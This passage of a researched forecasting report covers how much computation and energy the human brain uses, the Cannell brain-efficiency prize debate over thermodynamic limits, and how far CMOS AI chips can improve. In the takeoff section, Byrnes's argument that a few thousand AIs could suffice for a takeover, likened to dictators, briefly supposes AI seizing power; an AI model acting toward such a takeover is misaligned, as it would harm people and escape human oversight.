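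Simulating the brain takes more computation than matching its performance, because researchers don't yet know which details matter and a simulation has to include any that might. Even the simplest level in the table updates every synapse at fixed intervals. With 10^15 synapses, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates a second, it would need 10^19 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith points out that the 10^18 in the original estimate seems inconsistent with this. The spike count is far lower because it includes operations for a synapse only when a signal arrives.

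The 6502 microprocessor shows how inefficient it can be to simulate a system part by part. The original chip ran at about a million cycles per second. When programmers simulated it transistor by transistor on a computer with a clock about a thousand times faster, the simulation ran at only about a thousand cycles per second, making it about a million times less efficient than the chip. An emulator that reproduced only the effect of each instruction would have run the same software with far less computation.

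Forecasting the cost of running AI depends on estimating the computation needed to match human performance. A model that drafts contracts has to produce good contracts, but it doesn't have to reproduce the voltages in a lawyer's neurons. Estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain would matter to someone who wanted to run a copy of a particular person's brain.

### How much one neuron computes

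The main reason to doubt the range of 10^13 to 10^17 is that a single neuron may do far more than add up its inputs. Most inputs arrive on the neuron's dendrites, branching fibres that lead to the cell body. Dendrites combine signals in complicated ways that simple models leave out by treating them as wires. Some dendrites also produce spikes of their own. In live animals, Moore and colleagues (2017) measured five to ten times as many spikes in dendrites as in cell bodies.

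Dario Amodei, another adviser to the project, argued that the branching shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can add. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, a model that adds them up and then applies one nonlinear function, such as a threshold, takes 1,010 FLOP if the function takes 10. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own function, raises the total to 1,120. A tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so even a model with the most branching possible takes about 11 times as many FLOP as the simple one.

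However, this argument assumes that the simple model already does arithmetic for every input at every time step, whereas the estimate based on spikes counts arithmetic only when a spike arrives. If the program had to recalculate 100 or 1,000 branches every millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, the total could rise 100-fold or 1,000-fold.

*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (Beniaguev et al., 2021) provides the best-known evidence for a high figure. The researchers trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond, from its inputs. In the 2020 preprint that Carlsmith examined, an accurate match required a seven-layer network. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. When the researchers removed the effects of these receptors from the model neuron, a network with a single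 hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

The table compares their network with three simpler models of when a neuron fires. Each row is for a program that runs the model at every time step for all 10^11 neurons.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit from an ordinary artificial network | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
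| Hodgkin–Huxley model of currents through the cell's membrane | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| Seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 10^7 | 1 ms | 10^21 |

The last figure is a million times Carlsmith's central estimate, but there are good reasons to give it little weight. The network was imitating a computer model, and nobody knows how closely that model matches a living neuron. The network also had to reproduce individual spikes and voltages very precisely, while in many parts of the brain the average firing rate may be all that matters. The researchers described the network's size as an upper bound and thought a smaller one might be enough.

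Predicting a system's behavior can take far more computation than the system itself usefully does. For example, supercomputers can forecast hurricanes, even though a hurricane can't do the useful computation that a supercomputer does.

Other detailed neuron models have also proved easier to imitate. Poirazi and colleagues (2003) used a two-layer network to account for 94% of the variation in one model, and Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) predicted another with over 90% accuracy using a single nonlinear step. These results don't settle how much computation it takes to imitate a neuron, because the studies used different models and input patterns from those Beniaguev's team used.

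Beniaguev's team proposed a more direct test in which researchers would try to teach a living neuron a task that otherwise takes a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple neuron models leave out something important. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

Better measurements would help, but researchers can't record all of a neuron's inputs at once in a living brain, so they can't check a model against the full range of signals the neuron receives. Even a complete wiring diagram isn't enough. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in the 1980s, but in 2020 there was still no simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and a shortage of computing power wasn't the main obstacle.

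### Whether the brain's figure applies to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, rejected this style of forecasting in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay aimed largely at Cotra's forecast. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one uses barely helps predict how much the other will need. Someone using the same style of forecasting could note that the brain runs on 20 watts and predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

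A strong objection to using the brain to predict when AI will match people is that enough hardware doesn't produce the right software. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer was already doing 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, hundreds of times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, but it had no program that could do everything a person can.

Carlsmith makes a more limited claim about how much computation would be enough. The claim doesn't cover how much AI will need or when it will arrive, so Yudkowsky's example doesn't refute it.

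This defence limits what a forecaster can conclude, though, because knowing what the right software could do isn't enough to predict which programs developers will find. Carlsmith deliberately leaves that question out. Trained models might need more computation than the brain or less.

Christiano suggested a reason the brain might also indicate how much computation is necessary. There are probably some tasks that use most of the brain's resources and that it does almost as efficiently as possible. No computer could match the brain on those tasks with much less computation. But a model can do a great deal of paid work without being good at those tasks, so this reasoning doesn't set a minimum cost for useful AI.

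### Choosing a figure and a range

A reasonable central figure is 10^15 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. It lies in the middle of the spike-count range on a logarithmic scale, and the middle scenario for the visual cortex gives a similar number. The figure is best used as an amount of computation that would probably be enough to match a human brain, with measurements of real models taking priority wherever they exist.

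A range of 10^13 to 10^17 is suitable for most purposes. Extending it to 10^18 allows for the possibility that every synapse needs an update every millisecond. An extreme case of 10^21 is useful for testing whether a conclusion would still hold if neurons turned out to be as complex as deep networks.

The high figures deserve less weight in a cost forecast than in neuroscience. Even if reproducing the brain's own methods took 10^21 FLOP/s, buyers would use a cheaper method if anyone found one. Low figures don't have this problem, because a cheap method that works will still work however complicated neurons turn out to be.

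The spread in estimates of the brain's computation affects the forecast cost more than any dispute about chip prices. On an H100 running at full speed and 16-bit precision, 10^15 FLOP/s costs about a dollar an hour. At that rate, 10^13 FLOP/s costs one cent an hour, 10^17 about $100 and 10^21 about $1 million. Memory could raise the cost further, since a model that stored a byte for every synapse would need thousands of chips to hold it in memory. But many copies of a model can share the same stored weights, so the memory cost per copy falls as more copies run together.

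## Judging how close the brain is to the physical minimum

If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it does 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. Forethought puts the physical limit for 8-bit arithmetic at about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, so the brain would be using about 600,000 times the minimum energy. This ratio is only as reliable as the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. A more reliable approach is to measure how much energy neurons use to process one bit of information.

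Some people who have done similar calculations conclude instead that the brain is close to the limit, and that AI hardware will have little room to improve once it matches the brain. Much of the disagreement arises because people compare the brain with different limits.

### Where the 20 watts go

A neuron keeps most sodium ions outside the cell and most potassium ions inside, which creates a voltage across its membrane. Every spike and every signal arriving at a synapse lets some ions cross the membrane, and the cell then uses ATP to pump them back. Signalling takes nearly 75% of the energy used by grey matter, the tissue that holds most of the brain's synapses, according to *The Energy Homeostasis Principle*.

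Attwell and Laughlin drew up the classic energy budget in 2001, for rat cortex with neurons firing four times a second. *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy use, gives their figures as 47% for spikes, 34% for currents in the receiving neurons and 13% for maintaining resting voltages. The remaining 6% goes to calcium flows and the recycling of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across synapses.

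Later work found that currents in receiving neurons use more energy than spikes, reversing the earlier order. Attwell and Laughlin had based the energy of a spike on the squid's giant axon, or output fibre, where sodium flows in while potassium flows out and much of the movement cancels out. In mammals the two flows overlap much less. The sodium that enters during a spike is only 25% above the theoretical minimum for producing a spike by moving ions, according to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*. That minimum is unrelated to the Landauer limit. The early budgets probably also underestimated how often synapses release neurotransmitter, as *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* explains. A revised budget by Harris and colleagues cuts the share for spikes to 22% and raises the share for currents in receiving neurons to about 50%.

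Human neurons seem to fire much less often than the four spikes a second in these budgets. Lennie's budget for the human cortex, which is the source of the low firing rate in Carlsmith's estimate, leaves only 13% of the energy for spikes and their effects. Most of the rest goes to maintaining resting voltages and to general upkeep.

A review of brain scans by Sharna Jamadar's lab found that a brain working on a task uses just 5% more energy than a resting one (Quanta Magazine, *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think*, 2025). That is only about one watt, but a forecaster still has to count all 20 watts because the brain can't shut down between tasks.

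In *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, Levy and Calvert (2021) separated the energy the cortex uses to compute from the energy it uses to send results elsewhere. They estimated that computation takes only 0.1 watts and long-distance communication 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. The rest of the brain's 20 watts covers other brain regions, upkeep and the energy lost in turning glucose into ATP. This is hard to reconcile with an estimate that attributes half the energy to currents in receiving neurons, and the result clearly depends on how energy use is classified. Even so, a 35-fold gap suggests that a brain-like computer would save more energy by shortening its wires than by making its arithmetic more efficient.

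### The energy neurons use per bit

In 1998 Laughlin, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Anderson measured how much energy the blowfly's eye uses to transmit a bit. They recorded electrical signals that carried a known amount of information and estimated how much ATP the cells needed to produce them. One bit took about 10^4 ATP molecules at a chemical synapse, and 10^6 to 10^7 when a cell carried it as a graded voltage or as spikes.

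ATP releases 25 kT per molecule, so 10^4 molecules release 250,000 kT, or roughly 10^-15 joules. Transmitting a bit at the fly's synapse therefore takes about 360,000 times as much energy as the Landauer limit. Sending a bit as spikes takes 36 million to 360 million times the limit.

The lowest figure may be too low. Schreiber, Machens and colleagues (2002), a team that included Laughlin, cite the same 1998 paper for a figure of more than 100,000 ATP molecules per bit at a synapse, ten times the number in that paper's abstract. The synapse's energy use would then be at least 3.6 million times the physical minimum.

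Levy and Calvert found a similar gap for the human cortex, where a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times the ideal energy. According to the notes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist, also expected neurons to be very far from the theoretical limit, because they use such complicated machinery to move one bit along an axon. He didn't think this was true of biology in general, and gave the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells, as an example of something very efficient.

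### Cannell's case that the brain is near a practical limit

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, a long essay on the forum LessWrong, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He estimated the least energy that a machine built like the brain could use, in three steps:

1. **Reliable bits.** Because heat causes errors at low energies, Cannell puts the minimum for reliable computing near one electron-volt per bit. That is about 40 kT at room temperature, or some fifty times the Landauer limit.
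2. **Wires.** He models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which has to pass the bit to the next and lose one bit's worth of energy doing so. This gives 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre. The brain has roughly a billion metres of wiring carrying about 10 bits a second, so its wires need at least a watt, or perhaps 0.1 watts if they can be less reliable.
3. **Synapses.** Cannell treats each signal at a synapse as an analog multiplication, in which the number of ions that cross the membrane represents the result. A count of N ions varies at random by about √N, so distinguishing the 256 levels of an 8-bit number takes around 256², or 65,000, ions. Cannell's figure is 100,000, which is also about how many ions cross at a typical synapse. At 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications a second, the synapses need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

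The total is up to two watts. Cannell puts the brain's power use at 10 watts and concludes that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for a computer of its size.

The third step is sensitive to precision, because each extra bit requires four times as many ions. The average synapse's measured precision is closer to 5 bits than 8, and a 5-bit multiplication would need only about a thousand ions. Cannell replies that the most precise synapses account for most of the average energy, and that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn.

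His minimum for one multiplication is about 10^-15 joules, almost exactly what the 1998 abstract implies for a single bit at the fly's synapse. The two sides therefore agree fairly well on how much energy synapses use but disagree about how much of it is necessary.

| What is compared | Brain's energy use, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, with Forethought's physical limit | 6 × 10^5 |
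| One bit at a fly's synapse, with the Landauer limit | 4 × 10^5 to 4 × 10^6 |
| One bit sent as spikes, with the Landauer limit | 4 × 10^7 to 4 × 10^8 |
| Computation in the human cortex, with the ideal (Levy and Calvert) | 10^8 |
| The whole brain, with a conventional machine of similar design (Cannell) | about 10 |

In 2023 Cannell used this analysis to attack Yudkowsky, who had put the brain about six orders of magnitude from the limit. A writer using the name DaemonicSigil replied with *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who admired Cannell's essay but couldn't tell whether it was right, then offered a prize for checking it in a post titled *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. The debate that followed tested all three steps.

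### Whether reliable bits must waste energy

DaemonicSigil accepted that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but denied that erasing the bit has to turn all that energy into heat. Bérut's glass bead is an example of erasure that doesn't.

DaemonicSigil worked this out for the contest in *Time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023). The procedure lowers the wall between the two states and then raises the energy of the unwanted state, slowly enough that the particle has almost certainly left that state before lifting it would take much energy. In the simulation, the chance of success approached 100% while the energy used stayed around kT.

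Cannell objected in the comments that the result was an average over many bits, whereas a computer has to erase a particular bit at a particular moment. DaemonicSigil replied that only the energy was an average, and that the erasure itself succeeded almost every time. Cannell also objected that the wall is made of particles, so moving it reliably must take as much energy as moving another bit. But the wall moves in the same way on every cycle, whatever the bit holds, so its movement creates no information to erase. DaemonicSigil pointed out that Landauer's own derivation also relies on moving energy levels in this way.

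A machine can also spread the energy needed for reliability over many bits. Suppose it erases 100 bits together and uses an extra 50 kT to make failure extremely unlikely. The total is about 119 kT, or 1.2 kT per bit.

*Refining Landauer's Stack* (Boyd, Riechers and Crutchfield, 2020) helps explain why both sides could find support in the literature. It studies erasure procedures that are symmetric in time, meaning that the controls go through the same sequence whether run forwards or backwards. The minimum energy for these procedures is far above the Landauer limit and grows without bound as the error rate approaches zero. The paper concludes that engineers should develop asymmetric procedures.

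Michael Frank, a reversible-computing researcher whom both sides had cited, also joined the discussion under DaemonicSigil's post. He explained that his figure of about 40 kT per operation was for conventional designs that erase a bit by throwing away the energy of its signal. More elaborate procedures could in theory get closer to the Landauer limit, but they take longer, and most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the controls.

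So DaemonicSigil is right about the physics, and Cannell's fifty-fold penalty fairly describes ordinary chips. It also applies to neurons, which have to pump ions back after they flow down their gradients.

### Whether a synapse needs so many ions

No law of physics requires multiplication to be analog. DaemonicSigil calculated that a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could use as little as 0.32 electron-volts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog version. Cannell answered that this calculation left out the many parts of a real multiplier and the wires between them.

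Both have a point. Hänninen and colleagues counted 512 erasures for an 8-bit multiplier. At the Landauer limit, those erasures would take about 9 electron-volts, nearly thirty times DaemonicSigil's figure. At Cannell's one electron-volt per erasure, they would take 512 electron-volts, which is still only a twelfth of the analog figure. Cannell's comparison therefore depends on the energy lost in the multiplier's wires.

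Yudkowsky made a simpler objection in the contest's comments. To pass on one spike, a synapse releases around 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, then thousands of ions flood through the membrane, and the cell has to pump all of it back. Each of these steps is irreversible, so he couldn't see how the process could be within even three orders of magnitude of the limit. Cannell replied that a synapse does far more than pass on a single bit, since it stores a weight, multiplies by it and adjusts it during learning. Yudkowsky said that this didn't explain why a synapse needed 10,000-fold redundancy.

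Cannell's answer explains why an analog synapse uses many ions, given the precision he assumes. It doesn't show that thinking requires analog synapses or so many multiplications. A commenter on the contest's results noted that FLOP/s measures what a computer delivers to its user, while a count of synaptic operations only describes what happens inside a brain. Even if each operation were as efficient as possible, the brain could still be doing far more of them than the task needs.

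### Whether wires have a minimum cost

Cannell's second step fared worst under criticism. Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, because moving it doesn't erase it. DaemonicSigil's example was a hard drive full of data drifting through space, which uses no energy however far it goes. Cannell had already exempted light signals and superconductors from his limit, but he considered both impractical for the short wires that make up most of a chip.

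Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in physics, argued in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that the limit was also wrong for ordinary metal wires. In a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, when the voltage at one end rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it. No tile copies a bit from its neighbour, so Landauer's argument doesn't apply.

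Byrnes traced the real losses to a mismatch in voltage. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal in a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both. The energy lost in charging a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so wires lose about 500,000 times more energy than they need to. Avoiding that would take a new kind of switch or billions of tiny voltage converters, and Byrnes doubted that anyone would get either into commercial chips soon.

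His formula gives roughly the same losses for today's chips as Cannell's does. Cannell had treated the close match between his own limit and real chips as strong evidence for the tile model, but the match doesn't favor either model, because both predict it.

A commenter called spxtr gave a counterexample to Cannell's lower bound of 10 femtojoules (1 femtojoule is 10^-15 joules) per bit per millimetre. When one watt at 5 gigahertz enters a particular 100-metre coaxial cable, 94 milliwatts come out the other end. In theory that is enough to carry 160 billion bits a second, at a loss of about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

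The cable is far thicker than a wire on a chip, and Cannell based his defence mainly on this difference. He regretted calling the limit "fundamental" and restated it as a trade-off, in which thicker or slower wires use less energy per bit. As evidence, he noted that axons and copper wires use similar amounts of energy for their size, though evolution and engineers arrived at them separately. This is a reasonable argument about what is practical. But he also put the loss in myelinated axons, which have a fatty insulating layer, at about 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, so some of the brain's wiring uses less energy than his original bound allows.

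### What the contest settled

Gietelink Oldenziel had promised to reward serious engagement with the technical claims and not to judge who was right. The contest drew more than a hundred detailed comments. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and Ege Erdil won $150 each. Erdil had first proposed testing the limit on a real cable. Cannell paid part of the prize money himself.

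The organiser, a self-described layman, had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas but was much more sceptical of them by the end of the contest. He thought the tile model was probably invalid but still valued Cannell's discussion of design trade-offs. One judge's change of mind is weak evidence, but the cable and the physics of wires support his conclusion.

Cannell also narrowed his claim to conventional computers, which erase information and lose the energy of each signal. He said that he had always meant these, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. DaemonicSigil had objected that calling this a thermodynamic limit made a judgement about engineering sound like a law of physics. The narrower claim may well be true. If it is, doing the brain's work on much less than 20 watts will probably require a different kind of machine, or a way to do the work with fewer operations.

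### What brain efficiency implies for the speed of AI takeoff

Cannell wanted to know how close the brain is to the limit because the answer might help predict takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the brain were six orders of magnitude from the practical limit, he reasoned, hardware could improve a millionfold after matching it. He thought this would take perhaps two decades at the usual pace, and much less if AI did the research. If the brain is already near the limit, AI would reach human level only after most of the possible hardware improvement had been made, and takeoff would be slower.

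Two decades looks too short for a millionfold improvement in energy efficiency, which would take 41 to 54 years at the 29% to 40% annual improvement implied by Epoch AI's figures. So even if Cannell is wrong about the limit, a fast takeoff driven by chip efficiency would require much faster progress.

Cannell's critics mostly disputed what he concluded about AI takeoff from the brain's efficiency. Byrnes thought the technical dispute hardly mattered, because even an AI that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would cost less per hour in electricity than his local minimum wage. It would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell replied that at 20 kilowatts each, even five terawatts, more than his figure for world power production, would run only 250 million AIs. That is still more workers than the United States has, and the AIs could work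 around the clock. Both agreed that the world would run short of chips long before it ran short of electricity.

Byrnes also argued that a takeover might not need many AIs. Cannell had estimated that the chips Nvidia made in 2021 could do as much computation as five million brains. Byrnes estimated that memory limits might reduce that to about 5,000, but he thought even that many could be enough, since some dictators had seized large parts of the world with one brain each. Those dictators also had armies and followers, so the comparison shows only that a few minds can have a large effect.

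The brain's efficiency is also relative to constraints that engineers don't share. A brain has to fit through the birth canal, grow out of living cells and run on the food its owner can find. A data centre can be as large as its owner can afford, and can use liquid cooling and a dedicated power station. Engineers might also run an artificial brain faster than a biological one. Cannell estimates that an artificial brain using 10 watts at the brain's own pace would use 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that pace. It would also do a thousand times as much work, so the energy for each hour's worth of thinking would stay the same. Cannell said that speed would probably be the biggest effect of digital minds, ahead of any gain in efficiency.

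Software is the largest gap in Cannell's argument, since better programs could do the same task with fewer operations. He answered that evolution had optimised the brain's learning methods over the same period as its hardware, so they should be efficient too, though he called this argument "softer and less quantitative". Critics noted that people differ greatly in what they can achieve with brains that use about the same power. Prices since then also count against him. Roodman and Bye found them falling 13-fold a year, far faster than chip efficiency is improving, so most of the fall must come from something else.

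The dispute makes little difference to running costs. Even if a human-level AI could never run on less than 20 watts, its electricity would cost only about five cents a day. That minimum would matter more to someone with a fixed supply of power, because it would limit them to 50 million AIs per gigawatt.

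## Finding how much more efficient ordinary chips can get

Nearly every AI model runs on CMOS chips, which use the transistor technology found in almost all digital electronics. CMOS chips lose the energy of each signal as heat, so they will never get close to the Landauer limit. They can still become much more efficient, and a forecaster needs to know how far their efficiency today is from the brain's and from the practical limit for CMOS.

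### The efficiency of a current chip

Nvidia's June 2026 data sheet for its newest AI chip, Rubin, lists a peak speed at each precision and assumes 1,800 watts per chip in one of its comparisons. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives a higher rating of 2,300 watts, from an unofficial source. Dividing speed by power gives the chip's efficiency:

| Precision | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | FLOP/J at 1,800 W | FLOP/J at 2,300 W |
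|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^12 |
| 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^16 | 9.7 × 10^12 | 7.6 × 10^12 |
| 4-bit | 3.5 × 10^16 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 1.5 × 10^13 |

Going from 16 bits to 4 makes Rubin almost nine times as efficient, about twice what the usual rule predicts. Nvidia has evidently designed the chip around low-precision arithmetic. At 16 bits, Rubin is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the four-years-older H100, which achieves 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J at its rated 700 watts. Comparing the H100 at 16 bits with Rubin at 4 bits would suggest an 11-fold to 14-fold gain.

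The data sheet also lists 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s for 4-bit inference, but this is a "sparse" figure, which counts calculations the chip can skip. The table uses the "dense" figures, which exclude them.

Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, which is 2,500 watts per chip when all of the site's power is counted. That works out to 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/J at 4 bits. All of these are peak figures.

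### A model of the ceiling

Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy that a CMOS chip could use for one 4-bit operation. Their model adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

**energy per FLOP = switches × energy per switch + wires × capacitance per metre × wire length × voltage²**

Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire takes up per volt. A chip signals a 1 by charging a wire and a 0 by draining it, and the energy ends up as heat. The model assumes one wire for each switch and gives every quantity a range:

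| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| Capacitance of a wire | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The energy per switch, from about 7 kT to 240 kT, includes a margin for reliability. In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) calculate that reliable logic needs at least about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules (an attojoule is 10^-18 joules), per switch. They calculate that one of today's best transistors uses 30 to 50 attojoules, roughly 100 times that minimum.

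Wires are harder to improve. Their capacitance stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. A better insulator could reduce it by a factor of four at most, and the best insulators tend to be too brittle for chipmaking. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal. Spacing the wires further apart makes the chip bigger, so signals have further to travel, and even light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an H100. The low end of the capacitance range, a tenth of today's value, is therefore optimistic.

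Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire per switch, five times the spacing between transistors in the newest manufacturing processes. They assume this ratio will hold as transistors shrink. Their longest estimate of future wire length uses the transistor spacing the industry expects in 2037, and their shortest assumes transistors 2.5 nanometres wide.

On its own, the transistor term allows between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/J. The extreme values for wires multiply out to between 2.4 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^19. (The paper prints 1.3 × 10^18 for the top of this range, apparently a slip, since a later passage uses 10^19.)

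The third possible loss is leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even when it is off. In a chip with as many transistors as the H100, older flat transistors would leak about 520 watts. Modern transistors with raised, fin-shaped channels would leak about 0.01 watts, so Ho and colleagues left leakage out of the final model.

They then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and calculated the efficiency each time. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J at 4 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. The ceiling could therefore easily be as low as 9 × 10^14 or as high as 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/J.

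### Why voltage stopped falling

In the model, the energy that wires use scales with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage would save three-quarters of it. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues describe how the industry once relied on this in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*. In 1974 Robert Dennard showed that if voltage shrank in step with the transistors, each new generation would be faster and cheaper, and would use no more power for the same area of chip. That worked for about three decades, but Mamaluy and colleagues say that voltage has effectively stopped falling. Transistors still use less energy as they shrink, but only because smaller ones hold less charge.

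The obstacle is heat, which always gives some electrons enough energy to get through a transistor that is off. At room temperature, it takes at least 60 millivolts to cut this leakage current tenfold, a limit that Bits&Chips' *Nanowire transistor escapes the Boltzmann tyranny* describes as a floor on the operating voltage of CMOS. Using 0.2 volts to turn a transistor off therefore reduces the current about 2,000-fold at best. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that practical chips need this 0.2 volts to control leakage and another 0.3 volts to drive enough current when the transistor is on. Today's chips use about 0.7 volts, so lowering this to 0.5 volts would only halve the energy.

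In theory a transistor can switch at 36 millivolts, but it would then carry only four times as much current when on as when off. Very low voltages also make circuits slow, so current leaks for longer during each operation. One study found that a multiplier used the least energy at about 0.2 volts.

The 2022 industry roadmap behind several of the model's ranges implies much less improvement than the central estimate. It projects 0.6 volts, a transistor spacing that implies 190 nanometres of wire per switch, and no fall in capacitance. With 300 switches per operation, the middle of the range, those values give a ceiling of 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/J at 4 bits, only 12 to 16 times Rubin's efficiency. Reaching the central estimate would take improvements in wires and voltage beyond those in the roadmap, or circuits that need far fewer switches.

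### Checking the claim of 200-fold room

Ho and colleagues compared their ceiling with the H100 at 16 bits. They assumed that an operation's energy grows with the square of its precision, which lowers the ceiling to 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J, or 207 times the H100's efficiency.

For Rubin, the same method gives room for efficiency to improve 130 to 170 times at 16 bits, 120 to 155 times at 8 bits and 240 to 310 times at 4 bits. AMD's MI455X performs 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. At its projected 1,700 watts, it would have room to improve almost exactly 200 times. The original figure is still a fair summary, though the factor-of-five uncertainty in the ceiling affects the estimate far more than the choice of chip does.

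*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more pessimistic. It puts the minimum energy for CMOS chips at around 100 femtojoules per operation, or 10^13 FLOP/J, and concludes that progress is already flattening as chips approach this limit. But Rubin's 4-bit operations take only 52 to 66 femtojoules each, so the limit can't apply to ordinary chips in general. It might still apply to 16-bit arithmetic, where Rubin uses at least 450 femtojoules per operation, but the review doesn't state a precision.

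### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules). Sending one bit across a chip takes 0.6 picojoules, and reading one bit from DRAM, the separate memory chips that hold a model's weights, takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as doing arithmetic with it.

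Moving data farther takes more energy because a longer wire has more capacitance to charge. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) cites studies in which the energy per bit rises anywhere from linearly to cubically with distance, because long connections also need extra circuitry to keep the signal strong. Some published figures exaggerate the problem, however. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for reading 64 bits from memory, or 20 to 40 per bit, but those numbers come from a much older generation of chips.

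Rubin can read 22 terabytes a second from its memory. At 5 picojoules per bit, reading at that rate would use 880 watts, or 38% to 49% of the chip's power. To reach its peak speed at 4 bits, the chip has to do about 800 operations for every 4-bit number it reads, so it must reuse each number many times. Lower precision also saves energy on memory reads, because each number has fewer bits to move. Google Cloud gives this as one reason for adding 4-bit arithmetic to its TPU 8t chip.

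The CMOS ceiling leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from memory, because Ho and colleagues treated the short wires inside an arithmetic unit as representative of the whole chip. Their central estimate is 0.2 femtojoules per operation. Fetching a 4-bit number at today's 5 picojoules per bit would take about 100,000 times as much. A chip could approach the ceiling only if memory also became far more efficient, or if software reused each number far more often.

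Memory speed has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) studied the best Nvidia chip of each year from 2007 to 2025. 16-bit arithmetic speed per watt grew 55% a year, but memory read speed per watt grew only 19% a year.

### Koomey's law and the years left

Koomey's law is the observation that the number of computations per joule doubles at regular intervals. From the 1940s to 2000 it doubled about every 1.6 years, growing more than ten-billion-fold in total. After 2000 the doubling time lengthened to about 2.6 years, according to an article in Electronic Design, as physical limits made small transistors harder to improve. This cut the gain per decade from roughly 100-fold to 16-fold.

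Several measurements of the pace are available, and each implies a different time to use up a 200-fold gain:

| What doubled | Doubling time | Years for a 200-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Computers in general, 1940s to 2000 | 1.6 years | 12 |
| Computers in general, after 2000 | 2.6 years | 20 |
| Most efficient supercomputer, 2013 to 2023 | 2.6 years | 20 |
| Leading AI chips | 2 years | 16 |
| Best Nvidia chip of each year at 16 bits, 2007 to 2025 | 1.6 years | 12 |

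The supercomputer figure comes from *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), which reports a rise from 4.5 to 65 billion operations per joule. The figure for leading AI chips comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Epoch AI also uses a slower 2.7-year figure, which matches an earlier finding for 32-bit arithmetic.

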